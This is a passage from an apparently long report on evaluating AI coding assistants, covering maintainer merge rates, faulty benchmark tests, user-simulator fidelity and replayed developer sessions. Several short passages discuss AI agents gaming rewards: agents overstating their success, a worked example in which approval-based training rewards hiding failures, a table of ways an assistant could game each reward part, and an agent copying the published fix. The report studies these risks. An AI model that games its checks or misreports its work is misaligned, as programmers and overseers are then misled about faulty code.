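Some of the 35 rejections reflect how strict or inconsistent reviewers are with everyone. The maintainers would merge only 68 per cent of the human-written patches, although their projects had merged all of them. If they had accepted passing AI patches at the same rate, they would have merged about 38 of every 100 AI attempts, which reduces the shortfall from 35 attempts to 17. METR makes the same adjustment by dividing each score by its human baseline, which gives a gap of about 24 percentage points. It concludes that maintainers would still reject roughly half of the patches that passed.

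The comparison isn't entirely fair to the models, which had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise a patch after review. In an ordinary session, a short comment from a programmer might have led the model to make many of the rejected patches acceptable, and the fault would then have appeared as pushback from the programmer. But METR also told maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made the review easier on the models.

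The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't fix the issue, broke other code, or was poor quality. Each reason applied to some patches that had passed the tests. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers rejected many of the additional passing patches for poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models in this respect.

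Merge rates rose more slowly than pass rates, by 9.6 percentage points a year, as we would expect if training on tests mostly improved what tests measure. The evidence is weak, though, because the difference isn't significant at the 5 per cent level and shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the comparison includes only models that were the best of their time.

An earlier review, METR (2025), used harder tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis, and passed the tests in 38 per cent of its runs. METR staff, who don't maintain either project, then examined 15 patches and judged none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of the four had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and one got the core behaviour wrong.

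The staff estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four passing patches fit to merge. But these are mature projects with hundreds of contributors and strict standards, and someone writing a script for personal use may not care about most of these faults.

### When the tests are wrong

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because its tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent of the audited tasks.

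The most common fault, found in 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, was tests that required a particular implementation. One set of tests imports a function named `get_annotation`, which is not in the task description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails before its behaviour is checked. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests required behaviour missing from the description. For example, one task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests also check the fixes for two others.

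OpenAI's other reason was contamination: models had been trained on the tasks or their solutions. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce original fixes or details of task descriptions from memory. A model that has memorized the original fix can also pass an unfair test, because it can reproduce the function name the test requires.

OpenAI found many faulty tests, while METR's maintainers found a wrongly rejected patch in only one of 27 issues. The findings are compatible because OpenAI looked at tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely, and because a patch that fails a faulty test may also be wrong. The 82 faulty tasks are about a sixth of the benchmark. They matter little while most of a model's failures are its own mistakes, but once a model can solve nearly everything else, they become a large share of the tasks it has left to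 learn. Training on them would then mostly reward the model for guessing what the test writer had in mind.

OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It withdrew that advice after a second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30 per cent of those tasks are broken too. Some have the opposite fault, with tests that check so little that incomplete fixes pass. Human reviewers chose this as the most common problem in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, and an automated review did so in 4.1 per cent.

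ColBench avoids one of these problems because the opening request gives the function's name and inputs. An assistant can still fail because it gets a hidden detail wrong, such as the field name `recognised_tribe` in the tribe task, a mistake a programmer would quickly correct.

### Grading code as a maintainer would

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built the FrontierCode benchmark to measure whether a maintainer would merge an agent's work. More than 20 open-source developers wrote its tasks, spending over 40 hours on each, and based the grading criteria on their own review standards.

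A patch scores 0 if it fails any blocker, a criterion that a maintainer would refuse a patch for failing. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. Some criteria use hidden tests, and others limit which files the agent may change or how many lines it may add. A language model judges qualities such as readability. Another check runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they should fail, since a test that passes there can't show that the agent fixed anything.

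Lu and colleagues also tried to avoid rejecting valid code. For complex tasks, a language model can adapt the hidden tests to the names and structure the agent chose. The developers then try to pass their own tasks' tests with a deliberately wrong solution, and write a valid solution that differs from the reference to see whether it fails.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43 per cent more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting unstated requirements that an agent should infer. For example, if the request reports a bug in one place and neighbouring code has the same bug, the agent should fix it in both places.

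Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 45.5 per cent, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8. Kimi K3 came last of the eight models with 17.7. The same eight had scored much closer together on version 1.1, between 43.9 and 54.6 per cent. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) introduced Claude Fable 5.2, which reached 49.1 per cent.

These scores aren't merge rates, because a patch that passes every blocker but misses some of the other criteria gets partial credit, and no maintainer reads the individual patches. The standard may also be higher than the one maintainers apply. In 80 per cent of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, and Cognition's reviews often found subtle cases that the original had missed. So some of the merged human patches might fail FrontierCode, much as METR's maintainers rejected patches that their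 own projects had accepted.

FrontierCode also gives the assistant no programmer to talk to. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes an agent working alone on a single issue, and Cognition describes the ideal agent as one that needs no repeated corrections or clarifications. An assistant trained to ask good questions gets no credit for them, so the benchmark is better suited to judging the code a conversation produces than the conversation itself.

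### What programmers keep

Another measure of acceptance is how much agent-written code programmers commit in their everyday work. In the SWE-chat sessions that Baumann and colleagues could match clearly to commits, 59.4 per cent of the agents' code survived. Users deleted 29.8 per cent, agents rewrote 8.1 per cent, typically after the user had objected, and users overwrote the rest. (OpenAI's figure for faulty tasks is also 59.4 per cent, by coincidence.)

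In a manual check of 100 deletions, the deleted code didn't reappear in the commit in any form in 92 cases. But the survival rate is probably an overestimate overall, because SWE-chat misses sessions in which the user kept nothing.

The rate had been 44.3 per cent in the April release. Agents may have improved, but between the releases the collection also more than tripled and the share of sessions using Claude Code fell from 85 to 69 per cent. Users may also have become less careful.

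Some evidence supports that last explanation. Survival was higher in sessions where the agent wrote at least 99 per cent of the committed code (65.0 per cent) than in sessions where the user wrote more of it (55.9 per cent). Baumann and colleagues say this could mean that the code was better suited to the request or that users checked it less. They also scanned each commit with Semgrep, a program that searches code for dangerous patterns.

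| Who wrote the committed code | Agent code that survived (%) | New security findings per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, at least 99 per cent | 65.0 | 0.47 |
| User and agent together | 55.9 | 0.15 |
| User alone | | 0.12 |

Users kept the largest share of the agent's code in the sessions that introduced the most security problems per line. They may have reviewed the code less carefully in those sessions, but there are other possible explanations. Semgrep flags suspicious code, which isn't always vulnerable, and users may hand over more of the work on the kinds of project where such code is more common.

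### Benchmark scores and productivity

A benchmark could misjudge many patches and still rank assistants correctly. *RealHumanEval*, a 2024 study by Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, tested this with 243 programmers and seven language models that completed code or answered questions in a chat. Programmers were generally more productive with the models that did better on benchmarks, but the gains weren't proportional to the differences in score. Programmers' preferences also didn't match their performance. The models are now very old, and none of them worked as an agent.

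METR's later productivity trial gives less support to benchmarks. In early 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 19 per cent longer on issues in their own projects when they could use AI tools, although leading models could then solve 40 to 52 per cent of SWE-bench Verified issues on their own.

The 18 issues in METR's 2025 review came from two of the projects in that trial. METR suggests that code which works but isn't ready to merge contributed to the slowdown, though this probably doesn't fully explain it. The reviewers estimated that the average patch needed 42 minutes of repair, while maintainers had taken about 78 minutes to resolve the original issues. If these estimates are roughly right, starting from the agent's patch should have saved about 36 minutes. To end up slower, developers would have had to lose more than that to other things, such as writing prompts, waiting,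 and reading code they later threw away.

A gain on a benchmark may still mean a gain in productivity, but the size of the benchmark gain is a poor predictor of the size of the productivity gain. Researchers have found a similar problem outside programming when comparing human ratings with the reward in tau-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations.

### The case for tests

Tests take little enough compute to run after every training conversation. They are also more consistent than reviewers, as METR's baseline for human patches showed. Flattery or a confident summary also can't make an assistant's code pass, because a test only checks results, such as whether `late_fee(3, "dvd", True)` returns the right amount.

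Baumann and colleagues cite earlier research in which developers with AI assistants were more likely to write insecure code, yet felt more confident about its security. They also report that Transluce, a research organisation, found that agents overstated their success in 1.8 per cent of SWE-chat sessions. Most developers in the survey on approving agents' actions sometimes approved them without looking closely, so a false report of success will often go unnoticed.

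Suppose an assistant solves 60 per cent of its tasks, and programmers approve 90 per cent of the correct code. They notice only 30 per cent of hidden faults, and when they miss one, they approve the faulty code as often as correct code. If the assistant reports its failures, it gets approval on 54 per cent of tasks. If it presents every failure as finished work, it gets approval on 79 per cent. Training on approval would therefore reward the assistant for hiding its failures. With tests that catch the faults, it would score 60 per cent either way. Rewards from live users carry the same risk whenever users accept work without checking it.

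### What a combined reward could contain

A reward could combine tests with measures of some of what they miss. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines test results with a list of weighted goals for each task. A language model writes the list before it sees any agent's work, so it can't tailor the goals to one solution. It then inspects the final code, with the test results as evidence, and decides which goals the code meets. A separate measure counts the simulated user's corrections, which shows how much steering the agent needed even when the final result is good.

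The next table lists parts that a combined reward might contain and ways an assistant could exploit them.

| Part of the reward | What it measures | How an assistant could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Correct behaviour | Find the published solution, or handle only the cases that tests usually cover |
| Assistant's own tests, which must fail on the old code | Whether the new tests detect the fault | Write a test that fails only because a new function doesn't exist yet |
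| Limits on changed files and lines | Scope | Skip necessary changes, or squeeze several steps into one line |
| Review by a language model | Style and maintainability | Add comments that make the code sound better than it is |
| Programmer's acceptance | Requirements that nobody wrote down | Present faulty work as finished |
| Penalty for corrections | User burden | Avoid showing anything the programmer might correct |
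| Code surviving into commits | Usefulness after the session | Add harmless code that nobody will bother to delete |

The first of these already happened in METR's 2025 review, where the agent sometimes found the human solution on GitHub. METR excluded those runs. Most of the other possibilities are guesses about what training might produce.

The rule for combining the parts of the score also matters. Suppose the tests are worth 0.4, a quality review 0.3 and the programmer's acceptance 0.3. One rule adds up the parts, while another, closer to FrontierCode's blockers, gives 0 whenever a test fails. The table applies both rules to three versions of the late-fee function.

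| Late-fee function | Tests | Quality | Acceptance | Sum | Zero if a test fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but untidy, so the programmer rejects it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Wrong but tidy, and the programmer accepts it at a glance | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Correct and tidy, but fails a faulty test | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |

The sum ranks the wrong function above the correct but untidy one. The stricter rule prevents this, but it gives zero to a function that deserved full marks. Neither rule can separate the last two functions, because they score the same on every part.

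To tell them apart, somebody has to check whether the code or the test is wrong. Reviewers could save time by checking only the cases where the tests and the programmer disagree, but that would have been more than a third of the attempts in METR's sample. They would also miss any faulty code that passes a weak test and that a programmer quickly approves.

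## Measuring how closely a simulator matches real developers

Fidelity is how closely a simulator's behaviour matches that of real users. ColBench's simulator differs from real developers in many ways. We need a number, rather than a list of differences, to tell which of two simulators is closer to real developers or whether a new prompt has improved one.

The largest study to produce such a measure used customer service instead of coding. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran tau-bench with 451 people in place of its simulated customers. Each participant played a customer with a task, such as changing an airline booking or returning an item to a shop. They chatted with an agent running on GPT-5.2, then rated it. Three separate groups of participants covered all 165 tasks. Then 31 language models played the customer in the same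 tasks with the same agent, so any differences in the results should come from who played the customer.

### The User-Sim Index

The study combines six scores, each out of 100, into the User-Sim Index. Four of them measure behaviour: communication style, how much information the user gives and when, clarification (asking questions and expressing doubt), and reaction to errors. A program computes these four by counting things like words per message and phrases such as "not sure" or "on second thought".

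For each behaviour, let *M* be how often the simulator shows it and *H* how often people do. The score is the Sørensen–Dice coefficient,

100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*).

If people express doubt in 10 per cent of their messages and a simulator does so in 4 per cent, the simulator scores 100 × (2 × 4)/(4 + 10), or 57. A simulator that expresses doubt in 25 per cent of its messages also scores 57, because its rate is 2.5 times too high and the first simulator's is 2.5 times too low. The score for a dimension is the average of its behaviours' scores.

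The score depends only on the ratio, so a rare behaviour counts as much as a common one. If people ask for an explanation in 0.8 per cent of messages and the simulator never does, it scores 0 for that behaviour, even though the difference would affect few conversations. The table applies the formula to some of the study's figures. The simulator is GPT-4o in every row except the one on identifiers, which describes UserLM-8B, a small model fine-tuned to simulate users.

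| Behaviour | People | Simulator | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | 7 |
| Polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% | 48 |
| Identifiers, such as order numbers, per message | 2.6 | 4.8 | 70 |
| Messages that express doubt | 7.3% | 14.6% | 67 |
| Messages that change strategy | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61 |

The fifth score measures outcome calibration, which is whether the agent succeeds as often with the simulator as with people. The researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty and calculate the expected calibration error,

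*ECE* = Σ (share of tasks at the level) × |success with simulator − success with people|.

Sorting tasks by difficulty prevents errors from cancelling out. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. With the simulator, the agent solves 90 per cent of the easy tasks and 30 per cent of the hard ones. With people, it solves 80 per cent and 40 per cent. The overall success rate is 60 per cent both times, but the calibration error is 0.10.

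For the sixth score, the simulator fills in the same survey as the participants about the same conversations, and loses points according to how far its ratings are from theirs. The index is the plain average:

index = (style + information + clarification + error reaction + 100 × (1 − *ECE*) + ratings) / 6.

### How the simulators scored

The best of the 31 simulators, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Comparing the three groups of human participants with each other gave a score of 92.7, which is a more sensible target than 100.

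| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 32.6 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 71.9 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 46.6 |
| Error reaction | 93.5 | 87.6 | 44.9 |
| Outcome calibration | 91.9 | 88.1 | 86.1 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.4 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 59.2 |

About two thirds of DeepSeek's shortfall comes from style and ratings. That may not matter much to someone who only wants to estimate an agent's success rate, but it should matter to someone training an agent to please its users.

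Simulators generally gave more information at once than people did and were less likely to object. A participant might write "Wrong reservation" and then repeat it, whereas GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else. This makes the agent's job easier. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8 per cent, and lower with the four models fine-tuned to simulate users or sound human. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute the lower rate to these models' difficulty following the task instructions, since they also scored low on the index.

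More capable models do not reliably make better simulators. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, while Claude Opus 4 scored below Claude 3 Haiku. The exception was OpenAI's models, whose scores tended to rise with general ability. All of these models are now fairly old, but the results give little reason to expect that switching to the strongest current model will make a simulator more realistic.

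Simulators also rated the experience more favourably than people did. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher than people's by 18 per cent of the scale for the agent's overall performance and by 55 per cent of the scale for its human-likeness. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

Tau-bench's reward, which mainly checks whether the final database is correct, matched people's judgments poorly. Participants thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that earned no reward, and thought it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33 per cent of those that earned one. Some of these disagreements may be the participants' mistakes, because a customer can leave satisfied without knowing that the agent changed the wrong booking. Some of tau-bench's tasks also have known faults. Still, ratings of efficiency, smoothness and willingness to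 use the agent again were almost the same with and without the reward, so training on the reward alone would do little to improve them.

The researchers tried to make the simulator more realistic by prompting GPT-5-mini, on 50 tasks, to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 per cent, closer to the 11 per cent for people on those tasks. But expressions of doubt rose from 7 to 13 per cent, further from people's 6 per cent, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This was one prompt on one model, and a better prompt might have worked.

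### When only the simulator changes

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on tau-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0 per cent of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9 per cent with Sonnet 4.5. Changing the simulator could therefore make a larger difference than a five-point gain from training, so measuring such a gain requires the same simulator before and after. Newer models may have seen tau-bench's tasks during training, which could account for part of the gap.

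The researchers also recruited people from four countries to do 18 of the tasks, which had been sorted by how often the agent solved them in five runs with a simulated customer. With participants from the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2 per cent of the time, close to the simulated average of 50 per cent. But it solved 30.8 per cent of the tasks it had never solved with the simulator, and only 39.0 per cent of those it had solved in three of the five runs.

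Part of this mismatch is probably due to chance. The same five runs were used both to sort the tasks and to calculate the simulated success rates. An agent with a one-in-five chance of solving a task will fail all five runs about a third of the time, so new runs with the simulator would probably also have produced a few successes on the "impossible" tasks.

The results also varied between groups of participants. The agent succeeded 50.6 per cent of the time with American participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with those who spoke African American Vernacular English. The simulator's calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A single fidelity score can hide such differences. Among programmers, they might appear between novices and experts, or between people writing in their first language and those writing in a second.

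Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real people to find out who had caused each failure. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9 per cent of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5 per cent of those with people. They blamed the customer alone for 40.0 per cent and 62.2 per cent, respectively. An agent trained only with simulators may therefore get too little practice at recovering from its user's mistakes.

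### ColBench's simulator and real developers

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (Chopra, Ghate et al., 2026) applied the four behavioural scores to coding. It compared ColBench's simulator, played by GPT-5.4 Mini, with 1,449 English dialogues from SWE-chat in which developers asked an assistant to write code. Outcome calibration wasn't possible because the developers had worked on different tasks from the simulator.

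The table shows how closely each kind of user matched the behaviour of real developers. The last two columns are for simulators with personas, before and after a search for more realistic ones.

| Dimension | Real developers | Default simulator | Initial personas | Evolved personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 79.3 | 48.9 | 64.2 | 71.0 |
| Information disclosure | 92.9 | 56.6 | 59.2 | 58.1 |
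| Clarification | 66.4 | 41.6 | 63.6 | 62.2 |
| Error reaction | 65.2 | 20.2 | 49.0 | 49.4 |
| Average | 75.9 | 41.8 | 59.0 | 60.2 |

The default simulator scores lowest on error reaction, at 20.2, which is unsurprising because it never has a chance to react to the assistant's function. That score should be compared with real developers' 65.2, which is well below 100 because they differ a good deal among themselves.

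For the same reason, the rise to 49.4 with evolved personas should be interpreted cautiously. The score counts emotional, accusatory and strategy-changing phrases anywhere in the conversation, so a persona can raise it by sounding annoyed at a good question. Training with such a persona could teach an assistant to put up with bad temper, but not to fix what caused it.

Several of the word patterns also suit customer service better than programming. "Use a set instead" may count as a change of strategy, and a pattern that treats "worst" as a sign of anger could match a remark about worst-case running time. The information score looks for identifiers such as order numbers and flight dates, but a developer is more likely to give a file name or paste an error log.

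The two sides of the comparison also differ in task and assistant. ColBench's developers want one short function from an assistant running on Gemma 4, a mid-sized open model, while SWE-chat's developers work on whole repositories, mostly with Claude Code. The same person will reply differently to an assistant that edits files for several minutes than to one that asks a question in every message, so some of the gap in the table must come from the task and the assistant. A fairer test would have real developers do ColBench's tasks with the same assistant, as participants did in the tau-bench study.

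### How Persona Policies evolves its personas

Chopra and colleagues' method, Persona Policies, uses personas that change how the user communicates but not the goal or the facts. The researchers start with a short program that produces the personas, and a language model repeatedly edits the program.

The program first prompts a language model for a varied group of characters suited to the task. Each character either has or lacks each trait on a list, which initially contains terse, sceptical, frustrated and ambiguous. The program then expands each character into a page of instructions, which the simulator uses in a full conversation with the assistant. Another program reduces each conversation to 19 numbers, such as words per message and the rate of pushback. These numbers also provide the four behavioural scores.

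Two measures then judge the group. The first is human-likeness, the probability that a classifier assigns to a conversation having come from a real user. The researchers train this classifier to tell real conversations from those of the default simulator. The second is coverage, which rewards a group of personas for spreading out over the range of real behaviour. If *a* is the average distance from a real conversation to the nearest simulated one, *b* the average distance from a simulated conversation to the nearest real one, and *d* the average distance between real conversations, then

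coverage = 1 − (*a* + *b*) / (2*d*),

or 0 if that is negative. Without it, the search could settle on a single type of user who fools the classifier every time.

After each round, a language model reads some of the most and least human-like conversations and writes a short critique. Another model uses the critique to edit the program, including its list of traits. One program that evolved on retail tasks had traits such as sending a thought in several fragments and answering only the last of several questions. It also included an instruction for some customers to withhold at least half of what the agent asked for, which seems a rather crude way to make them realistic.

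On ColBench, human-likeness rose from 0.31 for the default simulator to 0.83 for evolved personas, compared with 0.93 for real developers. But the classifier learned to separate SWE-chat from ColBench, so it may partly be distinguishing work on a repository from work on a single function. Coverage rose only from 0.57 to 0.61.

Most of the improvement in the four behavioural scores came before any evolution. The initial program averaged 59.0, compared with 54.6 for asking a language model for ten personas in a single prompt. The evolutionary search then added 1.2 points, well within the margin of error. Anyone who wants a less cooperative simulated developer could therefore get much of the benefit without running the search.

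Personas barely changed information disclosure, which stayed near 58, compared with 92.9 for real developers. ColBench supplies the opening request and the hidden code, so a persona has little effect on how the conversation starts or what there is to reveal. The real developers' opening requests may also be unusual. Kim, Gwon and colleagues found that Claude Code had written about a third of SWE-chat's opening requests for code, and Chopra and colleagues apparently filtered the dialogues only by language and purpose. If those requests remained, matching the real figures more closely would partly mean imitating Claude Code.

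The search and the behavioural scores also use the same 19 numbers, so a better score is weak evidence of a more realistic user. In an independent check on retail conversations, sixteen people read transcripts without knowing who had played the customer. They judged the evolved personas human 80.4 per cent of the time, real customers 80.0 per cent and the default simulator 46.5 per cent. The researchers did not repeat this test with ColBench. They did train customer-service agents with the personas and test those agents with people, which measures usefulness more directly than any test of resemblance.

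### Testing the measures

A simulator can match real developers on every average and still be a poor substitute for them. Suppose an assistant gets the late-fee function wrong in 30 of 100 conversations, and real programmers object in exactly those 30. A simulated developer that objects to 30 of the correct functions and accepts all the wrong ones objects at the same rate, so it scores 100 for that behaviour.

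In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether fidelity measures detect such faults. They replayed real sessions in which people had worked with agents on things like web apps and games, using both an ordinary simulator and a deliberately faulty one. The ten faults included approving broken work, pursuing a different goal, forgetting requirements and stating every requirement at the start. A measure counted as detecting a fault if it reliably scored the faulty replays lower than the ordinary ones.

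The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none of the ten faults, not even one that made English-speaking users write in Chinese and everyone else write in English. Three other published sets of measures each detected five or six. The test put the index at a slight disadvantage, because the index's word lists are in English and come from work on customer service, and because the test left out outcome calibration and ratings. But the comparison of ColBench with SWE-chat left those out too.

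To catch more of these faults, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues recommend measuring a simulator at three levels:

- whether it ranks agents in the same order as real users do
- whether its behaviour matches real users' behaviour overall, including how they respond after an agent makes an error
- whether each simulated user keeps the goal, requirements and manner of the particular person it represents.

The last of these needs a real session behind every simulated one, which simulators built from recordings have and ColBench's doesn't.

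In one of their individual comparisons, a gamer with no coding background asked for an overlay that draws a gunsight on the screen, and reported a fault with "yea dude its just like not updating". A simulator running on GPT-5.6 Terra replayed the session and told the agent which Python property it had mistakenly called as a function. Across all the sessions, this simulator put code in its messages about three and a half times as often as real users did. An assistant trained with it would get debugging help that most users can't provide.

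The three levels together detected all ten faults, although the same team designed both the faults and the measures. The measures are worse at judging single conversations. With a cut-off that lets through 5 per cent of replays with faults in the individual user's behaviour, the best measure keeps only 10 per cent of the sound replays. Using it to clean up a set of training conversations would therefore discard most of the sound ones, even if it can compare two simulators over hundreds of sessions.

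A simulator can also do well on one level and worse on another. Of six simulators tested on 351 sessions, one running on Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to real users' overall behaviour, scoring 87 out of 100. Its rankings of nine agents agreed with real users' on about 26 of the 36 possible pairs. A simulator from an earlier benchmark, SimulatorArena, scored only 79 for behaviour but matched real users on about 30 pairs, which made it the better guide for choosing between two assistants.

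## Building simulated developers from recorded sessions

To represent a particular person, a simulator needs a record of what that person did. Collections such as SWE-chat contain thousands of recorded sessions. The obvious way to use one is to put a new assistant in the repository as it was when the session began and send it the developer's messages in order.

Replaying the programmer's recorded replies stops working as soon as the new assistant does something different. Suppose that in a recorded session the assistant wrote a late-fee function without a grace period, and the programmer replied, "It still charges for day two." A new assistant might ask about a grace period before writing any code, and would get this complaint instead of an answer. If another assistant included the grace period from the start, the complaint would be false, and the assistant might break working code to satisfy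 it. Zhou and colleagues point out that the recording doesn't determine the right reply at every turn.

A simulator therefore has to reply as the recorded programmer would have in a situation that never occurred. Three benchmarks from 2026 attempt this, each using the recordings differently. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) uses only the manner of a typical user. *SWE-Together* (Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the user's messages and chooses when to send them. *SWE-WhatIf* models what the user wanted and what led them to ask for it.

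### A typical user's manner

SWE-Interact's tasks don't come from recordings. Raghavendra and colleagues took 25 tasks from each of three existing benchmarks and gave the full instructions to a simulated user. They modelled its behaviour on SWE-chat's expert nitpickers in sessions where the agent writes nearly all the code, because these were the most common labels. (SWE-chat's labelling instructions probably inflate that type.)

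The simulated user opens with a short, vague request, approves any reasonable plan and lets the agent build something. Whenever the agent sends a message, the simulated user receives a snapshot of the changes and can search and read files in the agent's workspace, though it can't edit them or run tests. It raises one problem, waits for a new version, then raises the next, until it has nothing left to correct. If the agent asks about something the instructions don't cover, the simulated user leaves the decision to the agent.

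The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved when it had all the instructions at the start and when it had to get them from a simulated user. The neutral user has the same task and the same access to the workspace, but is simply prompted to give the requirements when the agent asks.

| Model | All instructions at the start | Neutral user | Nitpicking user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7 | 29.3 | 22.7 |
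| GPT-5.5 | 48.0 | 29.3 | 25.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3 | 17.3 | 14.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3 | 13.3 | 14.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 20.0 |

Claude Opus 4.7 played the nitpicking user in these runs, and GPT-5.5 played that role in a second set. Averaged over both sets, the best models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, solved 26.7 and 24.7 per cent of the tasks, down from about half.

Most of that fall also happened with the neutral user. Opus 4.8's solve rate was 21 percentage points lower with the neutral user than with full instructions, and another 7 points lower with the nitpicking persona, a difference of five tasks out of 75. The persona made conversations almost twice as long for most models, but the evidence that it made the tasks harder is weak.

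Some of the loss probably comes from passing the requirements through a second language model. The tests check exact names and signatures, so an assistant can fail because of a detail the simulated user left out. GPT-5.5 labelled the causes of 287 failed runs, and about 12 per cent of its labels were for a requirement the simulated user never mentioned. In one case, the tests called a function with one argument, but the simulated user had asked for a function that takes two.

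If 12 per cent of Opus 4.8's failed runs had this fault and would otherwise have passed, its success rate would have been about 35 per cent instead of 27. The share of affected runs could be higher, because one run can have several labels, but some of those runs would have failed anyway. Either way, the success rate would still be well below 50.7 per cent. Technical bugs and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the labels. The strongest models had addressed over 90 per cent of the goals by the end, so they seem to need practice in getting details right and continuing to meet earlier requirements more than in drawing out new ones.

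The choice of model for the simulated developer can also change which assistant scores higher. In that role, GPT-5.5 checked the workspace four to five times as often as Opus 4.7 and spread the requirements over more messages. Opus 4.8 solved more tasks than GPT-5.5 as the assistant when GPT-5.5 simulated the developer (30.7 against 24.0 per cent), but fewer when Opus 4.7 did (22.7 against 25.3 per cent). These differences amount to only a few tasks.

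### Recorded messages, sent when they apply

SWE-Together takes its tasks from real sessions. For each session, a language model writes a prompt for the simulator that lists the user's later messages and the condition for sending each. In the late-fee session, the simulator would send the complaint about day two only if the new assistant's function charged for that day.

After each agent turn, the simulator reads a summary of what the agent did and chooses one action. By default it stays silent and the agent carries on. It can also ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement or ask the agent to inspect something outside the conversation. It can't interrupt a turn, edit files or see the program's interface.

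Wu and colleagues count how much steering each agent needs:

user correction = corrections + 0.2 × nudges

A correction says that the work is wrong or incomplete, while a nudge only hints at it. An agent that receives one correction and two nudges scores 1.4, and lower is better. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 63 per cent of the tasks with an average score of 1.38, while MiniMax-2.7, the weakest of seven models, solved 40 per cent with an average of 2.17. Across all seven models, the correlation between success rate and correction score was −0.92. We would partly expect this from the design, since an agent that makes more mistakes triggers more complaints. The correction score therefore adds rather little to a ranking of models.

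A run passes if its final code meets at least 85 per cent of the task's weighted goals. Only about 78 per cent of the original sessions' own patches pass, so the success rates should be judged against that figure rather than 100 per cent. The others fail partly because some goals ask for things a patch can't contain, such as an explanation to the user.

Four human judges saw pairs of sessions, each with one real and one simulated user, and tried to pick the real user. They chose the simulated one 46 per cent of the time, close to guessing. However, the simulator conveyed only 71 to 74 per cent of the original requests, depending on the agent. The narrow range helps make the comparison between agents fair, but an agent trained with this simulator would still be working for a user who asks for somewhat less than the original did.

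### What happens when 99 per cent of sessions are left out

Wu and colleagues started with 11,260 sessions from four public collections and ended with 109 tasks, a conversion rate of 0.97 per cent. These tasks are far from a random sample of the sessions. A random sample of 109 would be small but usable, as it would estimate most percentages to within about nine points.

The filters require each session to have several user messages, code edits by the agent, a public and fairly mature repository, a recoverable starting point and a result that a program can check locally. They exclude sessions in which the user wrote most of the final code and sessions whose main purpose was to manage pull requests, deploy software or work with a live service.

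That removes much of what programmers use agents for, such as the questions about existing code that are common in SWE-chat. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that SWE-Together has limited coverage of ambiguous, open-ended work. Reweighting the 109 tasks can't correct for kinds of sessions that are missing altogether. A score on SWE-Together can help compare agents that write checkable code for established open-source projects, but it can't estimate the average benefit to programmers.

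Other teams ran into the same difficulty. SWE-WhatIf could use only 65 of the 109 tasks and added 24 from a newer release of SWE-chat. *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (Huang, Du and Lan, 2026) kept 206 of 8,866 SWE-chat sessions, from only 13 developers.

### What the user wanted, and why

*SWE-WhatIf* replaces the list of messages with a model of the user's intents. An intent is an outcome or a piece of information that the user wanted. Each intent has criteria for satisfying it and may have conditions that led the user to ask for it or give it up.

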